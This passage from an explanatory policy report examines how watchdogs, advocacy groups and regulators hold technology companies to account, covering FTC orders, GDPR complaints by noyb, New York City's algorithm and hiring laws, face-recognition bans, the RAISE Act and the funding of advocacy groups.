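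Later events give the critics some support. In 2023, the FTC alleged that Meta had violated the new order too, and proposed to stop it from profiting from children's data. Meta fought this in court. Shareholders also sued Zuckerberg and other directors, claiming that the company had overpaid the FTC to protect him. The directors settled in July 2025, so no court decided whether the shareholders' claim was true.

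### What Cambridge Analytica had really done

The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, examined 42 computers, 31 servers and more than 300,000 documents in its investigation of Cambridge Analytica. In a letter to Parliament, the ICO (2020) reported that the firm had taken no part in Britain's referendum on leaving the European Union beyond some early enquiries about the UK Independence Party's data. The data from Kogan could not have been used in the referendum because it concerned American voters. By the time of the penalty, many people believed that the firm had used psychological profiles to swing both the referendum and the 2016 American election.

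The ICO also found little special about the firm's methods, which relied mainly on widely available software. The firm's predictions were probably much less accurate for people whose data it had not used to build its models. Staff doubted their leaders' public claims. The firm had advertised "over 5,000 data points" on each of 230 million American adults, which the ICO thought was probably exaggerated.

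But the ICO did find that data had been misused. It found personal data stored in various Gmail accounts with little thought for security, and plans to move data abroad to avoid its scrutiny. It suspected that some of the data had helped to target advertisements in the 2016 American election, but could not establish which data any campaign had used. Byline Times (2020) complained that newspapers had reported the ICO's letter as clearing everyone involved, when it was only a limited reply to questions from a parliamentary committee.

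These findings weaken Chopra's warnings about the power to manipulate voters much more than they weaken the FTC's case. The FTC had to show that Facebook had broken its promises about data, which it could do without proving that the profiles were useful or that any advertisement had changed a vote.

### A regulator's right to do nothing

EPIC got a quicker result with Google Buzz, a social network that Google added to its email service in February 2010. Buzz publicly revealed whom users emailed most, including, for some users, patients or former spouses. EPIC complained to the FTC a week after the launch, and the agency mentioned that complaint when it announced a settlement in March 2011. Google accepted a 20-year order much like the one Facebook later received. In *FTC Finalizes Google Buzz Settlement but Fails to Adopt Any Recommended Safeguards* (2011), EPIC welcomed the order but objected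 that the agency had adopted none of the public's suggestions.

In January 2012, Google announced that it would combine the data it held on each user across its services. EPIC believed this would violate the order and sued to make the FTC enforce it. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed the case within three weeks (*Electronic Privacy Information Center v. Federal Trade Commission*, 2012). Judge Amy Berman Jackson relied on *Heckler v. Chaney*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision that generally lets agencies decide whether to enforce the law. An agency has to weigh the strength of a case against its other priorities and resources, and courts are poorly placed to make that judgment. Congress can limit this discretion, but the judge found nothing in the FTC's statute that did so.

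EPIC had sued before Google's policy took effect and without first asking the FTC to act. But waiting would not have helped, because the judge's main reason for dismissing the suit applied to any decision not to enforce an order. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit upheld the dismissal ten days later, without a hearing, in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. Federal Trade Commission* (2012).

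The FTC did enforce the order soon afterwards, over a different practice. On the day the agency called EPIC's lawsuit "completely baseless" (EPIC, 2012), *The Wall Street Journal* revealed that Google had been bypassing the privacy settings of Apple's Safari browser. Jonathan Mayer, a Stanford researcher, had discovered the practice. Google had told Safari users that the browser's default settings would block its tracking, and in August it agreed to pay $22.5 million for breaking the Buzz order. EPIC could not force the FTC to enforce the order, but the FTC was able to use it once an outside test found a clear violation.

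### The right to complain in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, gives people much more control over what happens to their complaint. Anyone who believes a company has misused their personal data can complain to a national regulator, and a non-profit can act for them. The regulator must investigate as far as appropriate and report on progress or the outcome within three months. If it doesn't, or if it rejects the complaint, the person can take the regulator to court.

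The Austrian lawyer Max Schrems founded noyb, short for "none of your business", in Vienna in 2017 to use these rights. In January 2019, noyb complained that Spotify had not given a user all the information it held about him. Sweden's regulator had made no decision more than three years later, so noyb sued it. EPIC had no legal grounds to sue in the same situation, but a Stockholm court ruled that the Spotify user was entitled to a decision. In June 2023, the regulator fined Spotify about €5 million.

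European regulators still have some discretion. The EU's highest court ruled in 2023 that judges must fully review a regulator's decision on a complaint, but it ruled in 2024 that a regulator does not have to impose a sanction for every violation. Complainants have weaker rights in Britain, which kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. Its Court of Appeal held in 2023 that the Information Commissioner does not have to reach a conclusion on the merits of every complaint.

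The European route is also slow. In complaints against a company that operates across the EU, the regulator in the country of its main European office usually takes the lead. For many American technology companies, this is Ireland's Data Protection Commission. In May 2018, noyb complained that Facebook and Instagram were forcing users to agree to personalised advertising. The Irish regulator was inclined to accept much of Meta's legal argument, but its counterparts in other countries overruled it. It fined Meta a total of €390 million in January 2023, more than four and a half years after the complaint. The FTC took less than two years to turn EPIC's 2009 complaint into a proposed order.

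People who complain to an EU data protection authority have a right to a decision, but that doesn't guarantee a penalty. In January 2025, noyb calculated from official figures for 2018 to 2023 that only 1.3% of cases before these authorities had ended in a fine. The figure understates what complaints achieve, since a regulator can settle many small disputes by getting the company to hand over or delete someone's data.

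### Complaints since 2025

European regulators have continued to act on noyb's complaints. In September 2025, France's regulator fined Google €325 million, partly for placing advertisements among users' emails without their consent, three years after noyb complained. The French regulator could decide the case itself because the case fell under separate rules on cookies and electronic marketing, which do not give Ireland the lead.

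Complaints about chatbots have had mixed results. Italy ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data in January 2025, within days of a complaint from consumer groups. But in April 2024, noyb complained in Austria that ChatGPT gave the wrong date of birth for a public figure and that OpenAI said it could not correct the error. Austria sent the case to Ireland, where it was still open in March 2025. That month, noyb complained in Norway on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of two of his children. Because the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, noyb did not have to show that OpenAI had broken a promise. A group complaining of deception to the FTC would have to show that.

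A complaint can also delay a product without stopping it. In June 2024, noyb complained in 11 countries about Meta's plan to train AI on Europeans' public posts, and Meta paused the plan within days at the Irish regulator's request. Meta went ahead in May 2025 with clearer notices and a simpler form for objecting. The Irish regulator did not block it, although noyb had wanted Meta to ask users for permission first.

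In the United States, the Consumer Federation of America, EPIC and other groups asked the FTC in June 2025 to investigate chatbots on Character.AI and Meta's platforms that posed as licensed therapists. In September, the FTC ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they assessed the risks of companion chatbots to children. The groups' complaint may have contributed to this decision, but so may Reuters' August report on Meta's chatbot rules. The FTC issued the orders for a study and did not accuse any company of breaking the law. Its last comparable study of social media companies began in December 2020 and took almost four years.

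The FTC had changed by then. In March 2025, President Trump dismissed its two Democratic commissioners, including Slaughter, leaving only Republicans. In September, the Supreme Court let him keep Slaughter out of office while it considered her challenge. Much of what the public knew about the weaknesses of the Facebook deal had come from the two dissents of 2019, and commissioners from a single party are less likely to dissent. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman, told Congress in May 2025 that he planned to cut the staff to about 1,100, from 1,315 the previous autumn. The agency also began investigating Media Matters, an advocacy group, which may make other groups more hesitant to approach the agency.

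An agency's new leaders can cancel an order as well as decline to enforce it. In 2024, the FTC barred Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool, from selling a service that generated fake customer reviews. Andrew Ferguson, who became the agency's chair in January 2025, voted against the order. In July 2025, the White House told the FTC to review past orders for any that unduly burdened AI innovation, and in December the FTC cancelled the Rytr order.

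European regulators face political pressure too, and some have close ties to industry. Ireland appointed Niamh Sweeney, a former lobbyist for Meta, as one of its three data protection commissioners in September 2025, over objections from civil liberties groups. But a complainant in Europe can go to court if a regulator does nothing. From April 2027, a new EU regulation will require regulators to finish most cross-border cases within 15 months, with up to a year more for the most complex.

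American groups have responded by sending their complaints to more than one authority. The complaint about therapy chatbots also went to the attorneys general of all 50 states, who can enforce their own states' consumer protection laws. In August 2025, the Consumer Federation of America and others wrote to the FTC and state attorneys general about the image generator in Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. The generator had a "spicy" setting for sexual content. In January 2026, after users had made large numbers of sexualised images of real people, California's attorney general, the European Commission and Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, opened investigations.

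## Campaigns for new laws, and whether the laws work

When outsiders expose something that no law forbids, they have to persuade a legislature to pass one, and they seldom succeed. In *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) used a language model to classify what followed 1,060 incidents in a public database of AI harms. Only 7% involved changes to law or policy. The database relies mostly on news coverage, so the share is presumably lower for unreported harms.

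### How a scandal becomes a bill

Successful campaigns usually start with a legislator willing to sponsor a bill and a case that makes the problem easy to grasp. An advocacy group can help by having a draft ready, because few city councillors have staff who can write rules for software. A coalition then supplies witnesses and presses undecided members.

Timing matters at least as much. The political scientist John Kingdon used the term "policy window" for a moment when a problem, a proposal and favourable politics coincide. The expiry of Section 215 opened such a window for the USA FREEDOM Act. Illinois passed its biometric privacy law in 2008, when most of the companies that later had to pay under it were not yet collecting faceprints. New York City's council left a bill on police surveillance pending for three years, then passed it in June 2020 during the protests over George Floyd's murder.

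Groups that agree about a problem may still disagree about the remedy. In 2022, California passed a law covering online services that children are likely to use. It required them to assess the risks to children and to estimate users' ages. NetChoice, a technology trade association, sued to block the law. EPIC filed a brief supporting the state, while EFF filed one against the law, arguing that age checks threaten everyone's privacy and free speech. EFF and the ACLU also opposed the federal Kids Online Safety Act, which many parents' groups wanted. The Senate passed that bill by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House did not.

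### New York's algorithm law

In August 2017, James Vacca, a New York City councillor, introduced a bill about algorithms in city government. ProPublica's *New York City Moves to Create Accountability for Algorithms* reports that its COMPAS investigation inspired him. ProPublica was describing its own influence, but the first draft of the bill supports the claim because it addressed the kind of secrecy that the investigation had exposed. According to NYU Privacy Research Group's *New York City Council Hearing on Algorithmic Transparency Bill* (2017), the draft would have required agencies to publish the source code of software they used to target services, impose penalties or police people. Agencies would also have had to run data submitted by the public through the software and return the results, so outsiders could have tested it by changing one trait at a time.

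Neither duty survived. City officials warned that publishing code would create security risks, and by December the bill only set up a task force to study the subject. The council passed it unanimously. The New York Civil Liberties Union, the ACLU's state affiliate, had supported the bill and, in *City Council Passes First Bill in Nation to Address Transparency, Bias*, welcomed it as the first of its kind in the country. The unanimous vote is weak evidence of the advocates' power, since the final bill required no agency to change its software. The changes between the first and last drafts are a much better measure of what they won and lost.

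The law, which took effect in January 2018, gave the task force no power to make agencies answer questions. It also exempted proprietary information and anything that might interfere with police operations. The task force included academics and civil society researchers, but officials from the mayor's office helped lead it. At a public forum in April 2019, members confirmed that the city still had not given them a list of its automated systems, according to the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (2019), a New York advocacy group. The officials said that compiling a full list would be too exhaustive, according to a news report that Low (2019) republished.

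The task force also got stuck on which systems to count. New York City Council's *A Local Law in relation to automated decision systems used by agencies* (2017) defined them broadly, as "computerized implementations of algorithms". MuckRock's *With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps* describes a dispute over whether such a broad definition was an obstacle. One outside member argued that even a spreadsheet should qualify if an agency used it to make important decisions. This was reasonable, since the formula that cut care budgets in Idaho was a spreadsheet. But a definition that might include every spreadsheet in city government also made the officials' complaint about workload more plausible. They could have started with the systems that affect people's benefits, schooling or liberty.

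Outsiders did some of the city's work. AI Now, a research institute at New York University, compiled its own list of the city's systems in April 2019, and MuckRock, a public-records news site, requested documents about them. The task force published its report that November without a list. Nextgov's *New York Just Set a ‘Dangerous Precedent’ on Algorithms, Experts Warn* (2019) concluded that the task force had failed at a necessary first step. Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of AI Now who had served on the task force, told WNYC in *New York City Created A Task Force* that the city had stonewalled and that the report "could have been written without a task force convened".

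The city later began to publish a list of its algorithmic tools under Local Law 35, a 2022 law that requires agencies to report them every year. In Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026), the city's technology office says that the March 2026 report documented a record number of tools. But state auditors found that the city was still relying on agencies to report their own tools, so the total doesn't show how many are missing. New York City Council's *City Council Establishes New AI Oversight Office* (2025) reports that the council passed bills in November 2025 to create an Office of Algorithmic Accountability, which would assess AI systems before agencies used them, publish a list of those it had assessed, and investigate complaints. If the city had created such an office in 2018, the task force could have got its information there.

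### A hiring law that employers could opt out of

New York's next law, Local Law 144, applies to software that screens job applicants or employees seeking promotion. An employer that uses such a tool must pay an independent auditor to test it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. Fortune (2021) reported that the council passed the law by 38 votes to 4 in November 2021, and it took effect without the mayor's signature.

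Some of the groups that had asked for regulation wanted the mayor to veto the bill. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, said the council had weakened it behind closed doors at the last minute. The required audits cover race, ethnicity and sex, but not age or disability. An opinion article in Gotham Gazette, a local news site, called the law toothless and predicted that it would make things worse.

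The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, then wrote rules that narrowed it. The rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses the score to overrule a different conclusion. Two employers could therefore use identical software and have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies.

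The law came into force on 5 July 2023. That autumn, researchers at Cornell University had 155 students search for the required documents as job seekers would, for up to 30 minutes per employer. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports the results for 391 employers.

| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
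| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

The students found no audit for about 95% of the employers, but the study cannot show how many of these employers broke the law. Some might not use such software, or might have decided that their software falls outside the rules. Others might still be looking for an auditor, or have posted the audit somewhere the students didn't find it. Employers can also send notices to applicants by email or post. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for cases where outsiders cannot tell whether a missing document is a violation. They wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York.

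The published audits may also give too favourable a picture of the tools. Auditors calculate an impact ratio, which is the rate at which a tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool advances 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. Under a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination that deserves investigation. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below that threshold. They also said some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

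The law gives employers a reason not to post their ratios, because it requires them to publish a bad ratio but not to fix the tool. An employer that posts a ratio of 0.7 gives rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination suit. If it posts nothing and is caught, it risks a fine of up to $1,500 a day, or about $547,500 a year, which may be much less than it would lose in court.

### The audit of the enforcers

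The risk of getting caught was small. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of the law's first two years. Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that DCWP had received only two complaints about hiring tools. The state's auditors made test calls to the city's helpline, and 75% of them never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer.

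DCWP had also examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving matters such as the independence of a company's auditor and the quality of the data. Timko and Schmidt note in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 32 names came from publications by Cornell and the ACLU. Since the list included only companies that had published something, neither review could reveal much about employers that hadn't.

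*Null Compliance* attributes the weak enforcement partly to the law, which it describes as giving the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) no power to investigate on its own initiative. The state's auditors concluded that DCWP could act without a complaint but rarely did. Their conclusion is more damaging to the department, which had testified to the council that it was taking an "education-first approach".

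In its reply to the audit, DCWP cited limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread violations. But it had received only two complaints and seldom looked for violations itself, so it was unlikely to see such evidence. DCWP fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations, including better handling of complaints, but would not study why it received so few or set up a process for finding violations without them. A bill from May 2026 would create an AI office within the department to take complaints and recommend action, which would mainly help people who already suspect that an algorithm rejected them.

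Connecticut's hiring law, which takes effect in October 2027, draws on New York City's but requires notices instead of bias audits, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Illinois has gone further in one respect, because since January 2026 it has treated the use of AI that has a discriminatory effect on employment decisions as a civil rights violation. An employer there can't satisfy the law merely by disclosing the effect.

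### Police surveillance and face recognition

The ACLU's model ordinance on police surveillance lets elected officials decide whether the police can buy a surveillance technology. The group launched its campaign for local surveillance laws in 2016 and has since updated the text, most recently in the *Community Control Over Police Surveillance (CCOPS) Model Bill* (2021). According to *Garbage In, Gospel Out*, a report by the national association of criminal defence lawyers (NACDL), most of the resulting ordinances make the police describe a new technology's likely effects and propose rules for its use, and almost all require the council's approval. Many also require annual reports. The ACLU of Wisconsin counts 26 places with such laws, out of thousands of American cities and counties.

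A model bill makes it unusually easy to check how much an advocacy group contributed to a law, because anyone can compare the bill's text with the ordinance a council adopted. Differences between the two also show where opponents won. New York City's 2020 law, for example, requires the police to publish policies on their surveillance tools but gives the council no power to reject a tool.

In *New CCOPS on the Beat*, DeGroff and Cahn (2021) assessed how well these laws were working when at least 15 places had them. According to a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, they found much greater transparency where the laws had succeeded, but thought it too early to judge many of the others. New York had the weakest law, and its police had barely complied. Cahn had founded the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, which campaigned for stronger controls in New York, so this criticism came from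 a participant in the dispute.

San Francisco's surveillance ordinance included the first ban by a major American city on police and other city agencies using face recognition. Its Board of Supervisors passed the measure by eight votes to one in May 2019, ten months after the ACLU published its test of Amazon's Rekognition. More than a dozen cities had adopted bans by the end of 2021, including Oakland, Boston and Minneapolis. San Francisco soon had to amend its ban because the wording also covered city employees' iPhones, which unlock by recognising their owner's face.

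Police and their supporters argue that a match is only a lead for officers to check, and that a ban forces police to give up a useful tool because some departments have misused it. They can point to successes such as a 2018 case in Maryland, where police used face recognition to identify a man who had killed five people at the *Capital Gazette* newspaper and would not give his name. Better software has also weakened the argument that the technology is too inaccurate to use. But it doesn't make officers check their matches, and it makes innocent people easier to track.

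These arguments gained force as violent crime rose after 2020. In 2021, Virginia barred local police from using face recognition without the legislature's permission, but a year later it allowed many uses of software that met an accuracy standard. New Orleans banned face recognition in December 2020, but in July 2022 it let officers use the technology to search for suspects in violent crimes. In March 2024, San Francisco's voters allowed police to use new surveillance technology for up to a year before submitting a policy to the city's Board of Supervisors. The mayor, London Breed, had argued that the approval process kept useful tools from officers for too long.

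Some departments evaded the rules that remained. *The Washington Post* reported in May 2024 that officers in San Francisco and Austin had asked police in neighbouring towns to run face searches for them. A year later, it reported that New Orleans police had been receiving live alerts from a private network of more than 200 cameras that scanned faces on the street. The city's rules allowed searches for a particular suspect but not general scanning. They also required the police to report their searches to the council, but the newspaper found that most of the arrests that followed the alerts did not appear in those reports. The police chief paused the alerts shortly before the story appeared.

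### What makes a law enforceable

Outsiders often can't see when someone violates the bans, which is also a weakness of New York's hiring law. A disclosure duty therefore works best when it applies to everyone and when filing nothing is itself a violation. If New York had required every large employer to file a statement saying whether it used a hiring tool, a student could have found violations by looking for missing statements. Employers could still lie, but filing a false statement is riskier than posting nothing. A central register would also have saved job seekers from searching dozens of pages on each company's website.

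Legislatures have to word disclosure duties carefully. In August 2024, an appeals court kept part of California's law on children's online services blocked. It found that the state probably could not make companies report their opinion on whether their products might expose children to harmful material. A duty to disclose facts, such as whether a company uses a tool and what error rate an auditor measured, is more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge.

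An enforcer needs money and staff as well as legal powers. New York City gave the job of supervising hiring algorithms to a department that also handles many other consumer and workplace complaints. The department admits it has limited technical expertise. It could have asked the city's technology office for help but seldom did.

A right to sue lets the people affected act when the enforcer doesn't. New York City Council's hiring law, *Local Law No. 144 of 2021* (2021), created no new right to sue, although it preserved candidates' existing right to sue over discrimination. San Francisco's surveillance ordinance did include one, and EFF and the ACLU of Northern California used it in 2020 on behalf of three activists, after police monitored protests through a business district's cameras without the Board of Supervisors' approval. The activists lost in the trial court in 2022 because the judge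 decided that an exception for technology already in use covered the cameras. They still got a ruling on what the police did, whereas Local Law 144 gives rejected applicants no new way to get a ruling on what an employer did.

Businesses object that private lawsuits can produce damages far out of proportion to the harm. Illinois partly accepted this argument in 2024, when it limited damages under its biometric law to one award per person rather than one per scan. A lower cap on damages seems better than removing the right to sue, because it still lets people outside government enforce the law.

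### The RAISE Act

A state can still regulate the most powerful AI models despite organised opposition from the industry, as New York did with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman and former software engineer, sponsored the bill with support from AI safety groups, and the legislature passed it in June 2025. Technology companies and investors lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul to veto or weaken it. She signed it in December, after legislators agreed to replace much of the text.

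| | Bill passed in June 2025 | Version agreed in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plans | Developers must publish them | Developers must publish them |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 72 hours |
| Releasing a model that creates an unreasonable risk of catastrophe | Forbidden | Not forbidden |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
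| Specialist office | None | In the state's financial regulator |
| Right to sue | None | None |

The new text keeps the duties to publish and report but drops the ban on releasing dangerous models. Advocates also gained a specialist office, which the city's hiring law never had. The text largely follows California's SB 53, which had already imposed similar publication duties and protected some whistleblowers. SB 53 was itself a compromise. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed its predecessor, SB 1047, in 2024, which would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes.

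When the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, outsiders will be able to compare what a developer promised with what it does, much as EPIC did with Facebook. Only the state's attorney general will be able to sue to enforce those promises.

### The fight over federal pre-emption

Technology companies that lose in a state legislature can ask Congress to override, or pre-empt, the state's law. They argue that a national industry can't follow 50 sets of rules, and that doing so would be harder for a small developer than for Google. Many advocacy groups reply that Congress has passed no comparable protections, so overriding the states would leave people with fewer rights.

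In May 2025, the House approved a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill. This first attempt offered nothing in exchange, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that Republicans were circulating similar language that November. That effort also failed. In December, President Trump issued an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws. The order couldn't repeal those laws, and six months later states were increasingly regulating AI anyway, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

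Since then, supporters of pre-emption have offered more in return. In June 2026, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a 269-page House draft that would freeze state laws on AI development for three years. It would also require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and unions and consumer groups objected. One AI safety group told Roll Call that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

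A Senate draft in September went further. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, though it would still override state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The power to block models resembles the rule that New York had dropped from the RAISE Act. The states' laws probably improved the advocates' bargaining position, because companies that want relief from those laws now need Congress to act.

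A freeze on state rules for AI development would most clearly threaten the RAISE Act and SB 53. It might spare Local Law 144, which regulates employers that use AI rather than the companies that build it.

Congress did not vote on either draft before the November elections, when Democrats won control of both chambers starting in January. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that any strict AI law would have to survive a presidential veto. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) describes a federal standard as possible but predicts that the states' differing rules will continue. For now, advocates have more reason to defend the state laws than to trade them for a federal bill that the president may not sign.

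## Money, expertise and protection from retaliation

Advocates who defend state technology laws face companies that can far outspend them on politics. Meta spent $26.29 million on federal lobbying in 2025, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, citing Bloomberg. That is slightly more than EFF spent on all its work in its latest financial year, and more than seven times EPIC's annual budget.

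### Budgets

The figures below come from EPIC's *2024 Annual Report* (2025), a tax return published by EFF (2026), ProPublica's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) and the ACLU's *Annual Report 2025* (2025).

| Organisation | Financial year | Income | Spending | Main sources of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | 2024 | $3.0m | $3.4m | Grants and donations 52%, court-awarded settlement money 45% |
| EFF | To June 2025 | $21.6m | $25.8m | Grants and donations 90% |
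| ProPublica | 2025 | $70.5m | $51.3m | Individuals 51%, foundations 31% |
| ACLU | To March 2025 | $554.6m | $481.8m | Grants and donations 79%, bequests 13% |

ProPublica's figures are unaudited, and the ACLU's figures leave out its state affiliates' own accounts. The ACLU spent $122.4 million on legal work, about as much as the largest technology companies spent on federal lobbying. However, about 40% of its recent legal actions against the Trump administration concerned immigrants' rights.

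Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics, found that 11 technology companies and their trade associations spent $41.8 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, 10% more than a year earlier. It also found that six of the largest companies had 307 lobbyists in the first quarter, more than one for every two members of Congress.

Companies and their investors also spend heavily on elections. *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (Johnson and Kimelman, 2026) reports that technology interests put tens of millions of dollars into California's 2026 races. Leading the Future, a national fund, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI. EFF, EPIC and ProPublica are charities under American tax law, which bars them from supporting candidates.

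### What an investigation or a lawsuit costs

Most of the cost of an investigation is staff time. ProPublica spent $32.6 million on pay and benefits for its news staff in 2025. Its annual report lists about 175 news staff, an average of roughly $186,000 each. At that rate, a reporter and a data specialist who spent a year on one investigation would cost about $370,000, before editing, travel and legal checks.

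A single investigation can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. *Mother Jones* said its 2016 investigation of a private prison cost about $350,000 and that the accompanying advertisements earned $5,000. The economist James Hamilton calculated that a North Carolina newspaper's 2008 series on the state's probation system cost $216,500. Some tests are much cheaper. The ACLU spent $12.33 on testing Rekognition, although that figure did not include its staff's time.

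Lawsuits can cost more because they last longer. In 2022, ProPublica sued the US Navy for access to court records, and it waited more than three years for a ruling in its favour. Pay and benefits at EFF average about $169,000 per employee, so two lawyers working full time on a case for two years would cost nearly $700,000, plus the fees of any expert witnesses. In Europe, Digital Freedom Fund's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records more than €800,000 in grants to 24 legal projects, an average of about €33,000, which probably covers only part of the cost of a typical case.

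Winning a case recovers little of this money. Courts awarded the ACLU $7.8 million in legal expenses in the year to March 2025, about 6% of what it spent on legal work. The ACLU relies more on outside lawyers who work for free, whose help it valued at $42.7 million. In early 2025, President Trump issued orders punishing several large law firms for their past clients or cases. A judge struck down the order against Perkins Coie, but other firms made deals with the administration. The ACLU's figures end too early to show whether firms have since become less willing to help.

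### Dividing the work

Few organisations can afford every skill a technical investigation needs, so they often share the work. In the Pegasus Project of 2021, the Paris newsroom Forbidden Stories and the human rights group Amnesty International obtained a list of 50,000 phone numbers. They believed customers of NSO Group, an Israeli spyware company, had selected them as possible targets. Reporters from 17 news organisations identified many of the people on the list and persuaded some to hand over their phones. Amnesty's technical staff examined 67 phones and found traces of NSO's spyware, or of attempts to install it, on 37. The Citizen Lab then checked Amnesty's methods.

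NSO denied that the numbers were a list of its customers' targets. The reporters could not have answered that denial without the forensic tests, and without the reporters, Amnesty would have struggled to find so many phones to test. That November, the US government restricted American companies from selling technology to NSO.

Partnerships can also help affected people be heard by a forum such as a parliamentary committee. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Why investigative journalism should spark change in the world* (2024) describes how, after an investigation of British farms, a parliamentary committee invited three of the workers reporters had interviewed to give evidence. The Bureau, a London newsroom, considers what an investigation might change before commissioning it. This helps it find useful partners but makes it easier for critics to call its reporting a campaign.

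*Cross-field collaboration* (Stonbely and Siemaszko, 2022) examined 155 partnerships between newsrooms and civil society groups and drew on interviews with 52 people involved in such work. Newsrooms wanted extra skills and staff, while advocacy groups wanted a larger audience. Many of the journalists worried about their neutrality, but some found ways to take part without advocating for the outcome their partners wanted. For example, a newsroom can keep the final say over what it publishes and leave the lobbying to its partner.

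Interviewees also described tension over different working habits and funders who got too involved. Nearly 80% of the organisations had joined only one such partnership, so partners in most new projects probably have to build trust from the beginning. Stonbely and Siemaszko argue that working together makes an investigation more likely to have an effect, but they did not compare these projects with ones newsrooms ran alone. They also studied mainly projects that had reached publication, and one interviewee estimated that ten times as many never did.

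### Dependence on funders

Critics of advocacy groups often point to money from technology companies. In 2017, the think tank New America parted with Barry Lynn and his team, who studied monopolies, about two months after Lynn praised a European fine against Google. Google and the family foundation of its former chief executive, Eric Schmidt, had given New America more than $21 million. Anne-Marie Slaughter, who ran the think tank, said Lynn had repeatedly failed to cooperate with colleagues, and Google denied any part in the decision. Outsiders could not establish who was right, and such doubt is a drawback of relying on a funder that a group may need to criticise.

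The journalist Yasha Levine made a similar charge against EFF in *The Baffler* in 2018, arguing that it attacked government surveillance while protecting Silicon Valley. EFF does sometimes side with the industry, for instance against age checks. But EFF's *Annual Report 2024* shows that companies provided less than 3% of its income in the year to June 2024, and most of that was gifts that their employees or customers had directed. Its browser extension also opts users out of an advertising system that Google built. EFF's long-standing position on free speech explains its agreements with the industry better than this funding does.

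EPIC accepts no corporate sponsorship, but some of its money originally comes from companies that broke privacy law or were accused of doing so. When a class-action settlement covers so many people that paying each of them would be impractical, a judge can give the money to organisations likely to help those people, an arrangement called *cy pres*. EPIC lists the Google Street View case among its sources. Google's cars had collected data from home wireless networks, and the company agreed to pay $13 million, about 20 cents for each of an estimated 60 million people. Most of it went to privacy organisations after the lawyers had taken their fees.

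Critics object that the people whose privacy Google had invaded got nothing, and that groups hoping for such money may be slow to oppose weak settlements. EPIC replies in *Cy Pres Awards* that it uses the money to protect consumers' privacy and educate the public. It has also opposed settlements of this kind, including one with Google in 2013. *Cy pres* money is safer than a corporate donation because the company can't withdraw it when the recipient criticises the company.

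Income from court awards is much less predictable, however. EPIC received $1.5 million in court awards in 2022, $0.6 million in 2023 and $1.4 million in 2024. EFF received $6.1 million in the year to June 2024, nearly all from one case against the bank Wells Fargo. The following year, the category in its tax return that appears to include these awards fell by $5.3 million, more than EFF's $4.2 million deficit that year. Bequests are unpredictable too, and they made up more than 60% of what individuals gave EFF in the year of the Wells Fargo award.

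Many newsrooms depend more heavily on foundations. Grants make up 48% of the income of members of INN, an association of non-profit newsrooms. Lighthouse Reports, a Dutch newsroom that investigates welfare algorithms among other subjects, gets almost all its income from grants, according to its *Annual Financial Report 2025* (2026). A few foundations support several watchdogs. The Ford Foundation, for example, funds both EFF and EPIC, so a change in its priorities could hurt both.

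Newsrooms usually promise, as The Texas Tribune does, that donors have no influence over their reporting. Such a promise can stop a donor from changing a story, but it does less to stop a newsroom from choosing subjects that foundations like to fund. ProPublica is better protected than most because it has more than 80,000 donors and reserves of $70.9 million.

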